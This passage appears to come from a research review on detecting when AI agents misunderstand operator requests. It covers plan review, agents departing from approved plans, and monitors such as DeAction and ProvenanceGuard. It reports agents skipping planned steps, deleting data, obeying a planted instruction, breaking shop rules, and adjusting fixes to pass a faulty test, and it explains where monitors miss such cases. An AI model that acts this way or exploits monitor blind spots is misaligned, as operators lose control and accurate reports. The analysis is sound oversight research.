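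Some mismatches will not appear in any part of a plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed a developer who had received a plan that relied on a connection blocked by another team's network rules. The rule was deep in that team's documentation. Another developer said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An agent can't list an assumption about a rule it has never come across, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule either will find nothing wrong. Waypoint can, however, list the sources the agent did not inspect, which tells the reviewer where something might be missing.

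### Why approval does not bind the agent

An approved plan is usually just more text for the agent to read. The agent chooses each action based on everything in its context, including error messages and files it had not seen when it wrote the plan. It can depart from the plan at any point unless other software blocks the action.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how often agents do this. They analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported software problems (Felder and colleagues cite the same work with a count of 16,991). The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the problem, fix the code, and check the fix. Liu and colleagues scored each run by combining three shares:

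plan compliance = cube root of (share of planned phases that occurred × share in the planned order × share of all phases that were in the plan)

For the third share, "all phases" means every kind of phase that was in the plan or occurred in the run. In one run, the agent found the code, fixed it and stopped. Two of the four planned phases occurred, so the first two shares are each 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so the third share is 1, and the score is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63. In another run, the agent completed all four phases but wrote its test before looking for the code, so the score is 0.91.

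The four models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test on easier problems. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but frequently left phases out. Devstral-small followed all the phases in order but also took actions outside the plan. When the researchers moved the fix before the test, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first, apparently out of habit from its training. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, which suggests that a plan influences an agent less as other text accumulates.

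These plans were standard instructions, not plans that a user had read and approved, and newer models may follow plans more closely. Still, the results show why an operator who approves "write the list to a new file" can't be certain that the agent will do it.

Departing from a plan doesn't necessarily mean there is a mismatch, either. Agents fixed some problems only when they had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues examined, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing its fix to pass that test. An agent that skips a useless step may be serving the operator well. She should worry about departures that change the result she approved, such as writing to the customer table when the plan said the table would not change.

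Felder and colleagues followed 51 specific commitments that developers had added to their plans. The agents kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. This gap is weaker evidence for Waypoint than it looks, because six of the seven commitments broken in the ordinary modes concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and the seventh concerned how to organise the code. In those modes, the agents apparently kept every correction to what the software should do, whereas one of the two commitments broken with Waypoint was to include a screen for restoring items.

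Waypoint also includes instructions to work through each test and record the evidence, which the ordinary modes lack. The difference therefore reflects those instructions more than the review. Agents using Waypoint also took 21.7 minutes per feature on average instead of 15.0, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29.

In one ordinary run, the agent finished the work on the server and stopped, leaving out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. Its code still passed every test the researchers had written for the original request. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the feature was complete, and would have had to compare the result with the plan to see that most of the visible part was missing.

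A program can make this comparison. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a language model instructions for judging whether an agent followed its plan. In one version, the model checks the four actions after each plan. This could catch a departure from the plan early, but like the crossed bars on the A320's display, it can't reveal a misunderstanding in the plan itself.

### Experiments with known errors

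None of the three experiments planted a known misunderstanding in a plan, so none measures how often people detect one. He et al. knew which plans were flawed, but the flaws were technical errors rather than misunderstandings. Kumar et al. and Felder et al. counted what people asked for but did not know what those people had missed.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing detection. Thirty people read plans for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms, and accepted or rejected each one. Some plans came from conventional planning software and were all correct, and participants judged 88% of these correctly. Others came from GPT-4o and half were wrong, and participants judged 76% of these correctly.

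The first of these figures gives a false-alarm rate of 12%. If people also wrongly rejected 12% of GPT-4o's correct plans, they must have caught about 64% of its wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 5. The real ratio may be lower, because people trusted GPT-4o less and may have rejected more of its correct plans.

This is far better than the ratio of 1 in He and colleagues' experiment. The robot's plans were easier to check because a reader could follow each ball from room to room and compare the result with a fully stated goal, but participants' attention still lapsed. In another part of the experiment, they read a message explaining whether the plan was right and why before making their decision, and they judged only 88% of those plans correctly.

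*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did include misunderstandings, but participants looked for them after the agent had finished. Twenty regular users of AI agents read a description of a task, the request someone had written for it and the agent's work, and judged whether the agent had done the task correctly. In two of the four tasks, the request itself was wrong. In one of these, the person wanted the agent to post summaries of the relevant articles and file away the irrelevant ones, but the request had the two swapped, and the agent followed it.

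In half the sessions, participants could also see a diagram of the agent's steps.

| Type of error | Detected without the diagram | Detected with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The request did not match the intended task | 5 of 12 sessions | 10 of 11 sessions |
| The agent did not carry out the request properly | 2 of 11 sessions | 5 of 12 sessions |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. In one task, the agent should have saved books to three sheets, but the request mentioned only two. A participant noticed that the diagram had two branches instead of three. The missing branch could in principle also show up in a diagram of a plan, before the agent has saved anything. In another task, the agent mistook a made-up place in a job application for a European one. The diagram looked normal, and people did only slightly better with it than without it.

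People who looked only at the finished output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, compared with 17 of 23 for those who compared different sources, such as the task description and the output. An operator reviewing a plan can compare it only with her own intention, which she may not think through until the plan prompts her to.

Wu and colleagues' results do not give a likelihood ratio either, because every run contained an error.

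## Automatic monitors that judge the first steps of a run

An operator who skims the agent's plan, or who has turned to other work, can leave a program to watch the agent for her. Some of these monitors compare each action with the request and can stop it before it runs. Others look at the run so far and predict whether it will fail. The two can disagree, because an agent can fail at the right task or succeed at the wrong one. (Guo and colleagues' models for web agents did something else again, predicting when the user would step in.)

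### Comparing each action with the request

Ning and colleagues call an action misaligned if it follows someone else's instructions, has unwanted consequences or doesn't contribute to the task. To test how well a program can spot such actions, they gathered 558 runs of agents operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and had people label 2,264 of the actions.

| Type of misaligned action | Example | Number | Share the detector caught |
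|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a planted instruction | A document tells the agent to open ten terminals, and it does | 562 | 90% |
| Causing harm by mistake | The agent extracts a video's subtitles, then deletes the video | 210 | 74% |
| Doing something irrelevant | The agent opens an unrelated program | 228 | 68% |

More than half of the misaligned actions came from planted instructions, and these were the easiest to catch. They are poor examples of mismatches, because the agent is obeying a third party instead of misreading its operator. The deleted video is a much better example, since the agent evidently thought that tidying up was part of the job. Such mistakes are rare in ordinary runs. The researchers found only about 26 in the runs they collected, so they made the rest artificially. A language model picked a plausible mistake and where it should occur, and the researchers inserted it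 into a sound run.

Their detector, DeAction, works in three steps.

1. A language model makes a quick check. If the action is plainly a normal part of the task, it goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares that result with the request.
3. If the action seems misaligned, the agent receives the explanation and proposes another, up to three times.

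The researchers compared DeAction with two earlier methods, which they adapted to work with screenshots. Task Shield breaks the task and the action into small instructions and compares them. InferAct works out which task the agent seems to be doing and compares it with the request, much as an observer infers a robot arm's goal from its path. The rates below are calculated from the published scores with GPT-5.1 Thinking as the underlying model.

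| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 74% | 37% | 2.0 |
| InferAct | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| DeAction | 77% | 7% | 11 |

InferAct checks for a mismatch most directly, but its alarms were the weakest evidence of a misaligned action. A single click or command usually fits many tasks, so the task inferred from it can easily be wrong. DeAction's rates are much better, though the planted instructions account for much of its hit rate.

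It would also overlook some mismatches by design. Its instructions treat doing something as not misaligned when the user asked how to do it. An agent that edits files in reply to a question would therefore pass, although Tang and colleagues found this early action in sessions that went wrong. The people who labelled the actions had a similar rule, to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly support the task. Deleting records plausibly supports a request to clean up duplicates. The detector could flag the deletion only by inferring that the operator did not want to lose the data, which she did not state in her request.

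DeAction's false alarms had little effect on the agents' success rates. In ordinary tasks without attacks, it flagged 16% of steps, using a faster model with a false-alarm rate of about 25% on the labelled actions. Success rates changed by only −2 to +5 percentage points, since an agent can often reach the same result by another action. The checks took about a quarter of the running time.

### Tracing an action back to what the user said

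She and her colleagues set a stricter test, in which an action must be the only one that the request and its context support, not just one that fits the request. They call this provenance analysis, after the practice of tracing where a piece of data came from. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, makes three checks before any action that would change something. In the overdue-ticket example, the user tells the agent to "handle" the request and the agent proposes to pay.

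| Check | Overdue tickets: the agent proposes to pay | Customer records: the agent proposes to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool suit a step in the task? | Yes, the payment tool can settle a ticket | Yes, a delete command removes duplicates |
| Can each value be traced to the request or to earlier results? | Yes, if the amounts match the tickets | Yes, the record numbers come from the table |
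| Is this the only action that passes both checks? | No, the agent could also decline the request | No, the agent could also write a list |

The payment passes the first two checks and fails the third. The program then blocks it, and the agent can ask the user what to do. The first check should reject sending Daniel money when the user wanted to request it from him, and the second rejects an amount of $300 when the user said $30. A value doesn't have to appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the agent can trace a payment of $1,700 to that. Text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.

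Language models make most of these judgments. For the third check, the program hides the agent's proposed action from the model so that the model can't simply justify it.

The experiments tested 11 language models in this role on two sets of runs. One set came from Agent-SafetyBench tasks that lacked necessary information, and the other came from WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors. The baseline was a single question to the same model about whether the action was misaligned.

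| Runs | Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Single question | 55.7% | 10.9% | 5.1 | 0.50 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Three checks | 97.9% | 14.5% | 6.8 | 0.02 |
| WorkBench | Single question | 67.6% | 31.2% | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| WorkBench | Three checks | 81.3% | 13.0% | 6.3 | 0.21 |

On the requests with missing information, an alarm from the three checks is only slightly better evidence of a mismatch than an alarm from the single question, but no alarm from the three checks is far better evidence that there is no mismatch. If 20% of such runs contain a mismatch, the probability falls to about 11% when the single question raises no alarm, and to under 1% when the three checks raise none. When the agent itself said nothing about a missing constraint, the probability fell only from 20%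 to about 19%.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The Agent-SafetyBench false-alarm rate comes from only 34 sound runs, and the runs averaged only about two steps. In everyday use, many requests can be met by several actions that would all satisfy the operator, and the third check could stop the agent each time. The WorkBench false-alarm rate, however, may be too high, because some of the requests that triggered those alarms may really have been unclear.

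The program also relies on the agent's account of what it is doing. The first check compares the tool with the subtask that the agent says it is working on. Suppose the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent's plan says "send $30 to Daniel". The transfer tool suits that plan, the name and the amount come from the request, and the request has only one reading. All three checks could pass, even though the paper uses this as an example of choosing the wrong tool. She and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss a misaligned plan. They accepted this because a monitor that worked out the subtasks itself would be slower and might flag sound plans.

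### Predicting failure before the end

Monitors of the second kind look for signs that distinguish failed runs from successful ones, so they don't need information about what the operator meant. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how early these signs appear.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 with each search or page visit. They also measured uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Halfway through a run, none of these measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run they were all still below 0.70. The AUROC of the agent's stated confidence reached 0.85 only when it gave its answer.

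In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to predict failure from a model's activations at the end of each action. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. In a text-based crafting game, the probes could already predict failure after the first round for two of the three models tested.

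| Task | Signal | Early AUROC | Later AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Stated confidence | 0.60 halfway | 0.85 at the end |
| Command-line tasks | Stated confidence | 0.66–0.78 halfway | 0.79–0.87 at the end |
| Crafting game, two models | Activations | 0.81 and 0.86 in round 1 | – |
| Online shopping, one model | Activations | 0.59 in round 1 | 0.90 in round 3 |

The two studies conflict less when activations and outward behaviour are considered separately. Ruan and colleagues also tested a monitor that used only outward features, such as error messages, the length of the output and the probabilities of the agent's words, and it did barely better than chance in the first round. Both studies therefore found little early signal in outward behaviour, and Li and colleagues did not test activations. A model's activations may contain information about whether it will succeed that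 its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

The tasks also differed. More than a third of Ruan and colleagues' runs ended within two rounds, so the first round was not always early. Li and colleagues measured early prediction only in runs of at least 11 steps, and their agents often changed direction, on average 8.5 times per run in one benchmark. For one question, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for ones with a prizewinning pupil, and then combined the two. Its confidence in the first search revealed little about its answer, because it soon abandoned that search.

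For one model, Li and colleagues compared confidence just before the last change of direction with confidence five steps after it. The AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. An observer can't use this during a run because no one can know yet which change will be the last. In command-line tasks, agents changed direction less often, probably because their early actions had lasting effects, and confidence was more informative halfway through.

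The wording of the question may also have affected the result, because the agents rated how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be correct. When the researchers asked about the final answer instead, they saw the same late rise, but they tried this with only one model and two benchmarks.

An agent's outward behaviour can still give some warning if a monitor checks for patterns across steps. In a test with one agent and one benchmark, a second language model that checked for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through the run, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence.

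*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor for such patterns on complete logs labeled only as successes or failures. A small neural network processes the steps in order and updates its risk estimate after each one. The monitor's user chooses how far ahead it predicts, such as failure within three more steps or at any time. With the alarm set so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger it, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

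These alarms came well before the end but seldom at the start. The average lead was 0.15 to 0.39, apparently as a share of the run. In one case, an agent trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone repeated several repairs but never changed the phone's network mode. The first alarm came at step 13 of 20, after the agent had been visibly struggling for some time. An agent that deletes customer records without difficulty would give this kind of monitor much less to detect.

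### How much of this is recognising hard tasks

A monitor can earn a high AUROC without using any information from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. The failed run has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one. The other 18 pairs are ties, because both runs belong to the same task. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90.

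AUROC = (81 + 18 ÷ 2) ÷ 100 = 0.90

The monitor gives every run of a task the same score, so its AUROC within either task is 0.5. Its scores distinguish the harder task from the easier one, but an operator can't use them to choose which runs of a task to stop.

The problem is general because nearly all pairs of runs in a large collection come from different tasks. In these researchers' data, more than 99.93% of pairs compared runs that differed in task, model or both, so they measured AUROC again using only pairs with the same task and model. These are their results for 80,036 runs of a coding agent.

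| What the monitor used | AUROC over all pairs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| The first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| The first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often that model failed that task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In a second collection of 67,074 coding runs, the within-task AUROC was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested activation probes on coding tasks and found them weak early in a run. They estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only if the within-task AUROC were about 0.84 or higher.

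Ruan and colleagues trained and tested their crafting-game probes on different tasks, so the probes could not simply memorise which tasks were hard. But the probes could have learned to recognise signs of a hard task, such as a long recipe. The published scores compare runs across tasks, so they do not show whether a probe can tell a good run from a bad run of the same recipe. PrefixGuard has a similar limitation, because its designers have not measured how it performs on new tasks.

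Li and colleagues also pooled tasks, so pooling can't explain their weak early results. If stated confidence had reflected the question's difficulty early on, it should have scored well. It evidently carried little information about either the question or the run.

A monitor that only recognises the task can still help with mismatches by flagging vague requests for the operator to clarify before the agent starts. But it can't identify which runs have since gone wrong. If two agents are asked to clean up the duplicates, and one makes a list while the other deletes records, the monitor would give both runs the same risk score.

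### Whether the first labelled mistake is the decisive one

To build a monitor that identifies the step where a run went wrong, researchers need examples of such steps. They usually have a person or a language model read a failed run and mark the first mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested these labels in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They rebuilt the computer's state at many points in a failed coding run, let the agent continue from each point several times, and counted how often it succeeded.

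Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time whether it restarts from the beginning or from just after it reads the code. Its success rate drops to 10% when it restarts after settling on a wrong diagnosis, and to zero when it restarts after a test fails. The diagnosis is the decisive step because it accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points lost. A judge who reads the log may mark the failed test, because that is where the problem became visible.

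The main experiment covered 47 failed runs, each restarted about 331 times. Four language models each looked for the first mistake in every run. They found none in 26 of the 188 cases, and the other 162 labels were distributed as follows.

| Where the label fell | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, while success was still possible | 45 |
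| After the run was already lost | 43 |

The agent's chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 labelled steps (66%). This share is somewhat uncertain because Shen and colleagues could use as few as 16 restarts on each side of a label. With 16 restarts, a real fall from 50% to 40% would look like no fall about a third of the time. Larger falls would be harder to miss, and they were rare at the labelled steps.

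The judges also marked mistakes in runs that succeeded. Each judge read ten such runs, and two of the judges marked a mistake in eight, while a human annotator did so in only one. But when the researchers tested ten of the mistakes the human had marked in failed runs, the chance of success had not fallen at five of them.

Restarting a failing agent at the point where the measurements favoured a fresh start raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting at the step a judge had labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

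The labels may be more useful for detecting a mismatch than these results suggest, because the most revealing step need not be the decisive one. In Tang and colleagues' study, the coding agent was asked for pagination but listed making a page scrollable as a step, which revealed that it had misunderstood the request. It had probably misunderstood before it wrote the list, so restarts from just before and just after that line might show no fall. An operator who saw the line in time could still have corrected the agent.

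The restart method also misses misunderstandings that recur in every run, because it measures success against the agent's own average. If an agent always misreads a request, its chance of success is zero from the start and cannot drop. In 28 of the 150 coding tasks, the agent failed all eight attempts, so the researchers could not look for a decisive step. Some of these tasks may have been too hard, but a consistent misreading would produce the same result.

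### Confident, competent and on the wrong task

The agent that deletes the customer records may show none of the signs that failure monitors use. It is confident, its commands work, and it has no reason to change direction. At the end it searches for duplicates and finds none. A monitor that predicts whether the agent will finish its task could correctly predict that it will, because the agent finishes the task as it understands it.

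A monitor trained on benchmark results has this problem because it learns to predict whatever the benchmark counts as success. Huang, Hu and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of a retail agent against five rules, such as not changing an order whose status no longer allows it. The agent broke at least one rule in 21 of those runs. The shop's software rejected some of the forbidden actions, but in five of the 21 runs it rejected none. A monitor trained only on the success labels would treat all 21 as good runs.

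Monitors that compare actions with the request can miss the same mismatch because they have to interpret the request too, often with a similar language model. Suppose 100 operators ask for a clean-up but want only a list, and the agent interprets 90 of the requests as calling for deletion. If the monitor is just as likely to misread a request, but its errors are independent of the agent's, it will flag only about nine of those 90 cases. If the same wording tends to mislead both, it will flag fewer.

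Adding another monitor may not help much if it uses a closely related model. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, two GPT-6 judges marked the same step in 52 of 57 runs, while the pair that agreed most often among the other judges did so in 21. ProvenanceGuard reduces this problem by having the model look for other possible actions instead of settling on the most likely reading, but the model still has to think of those actions.

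An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it considered another reading of the task. In a pattern called strained coherence, the agent names a conflict in its reasoning and then proceeds without resolving it. Kimi K3 did something close to this in Lim and Neo's experiment, when it recognised that it had been asked a question but edited a file anyway. For the customer records, the agent might write that the operator could want only a list, and then draft the delete command. A monitor that can read this reasoning could stop the agent before it runs the command. This sign is useful only if it is rare in sound runs, where an agent may raise a doubt and rightly decide that it doesn't matter. It also can't appear if the agent never considered that the operator might want only a list.

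A monitor is more likely to catch that case if it has information the agent lacks. The method from She et al. can draw on sources beyond the current conversation, such as a long-term memory of earlier work. If records showed that the mail-order firm had always received a list, a monitor would have reason to question the delete command, even if it would otherwise have read the request as the agent did.
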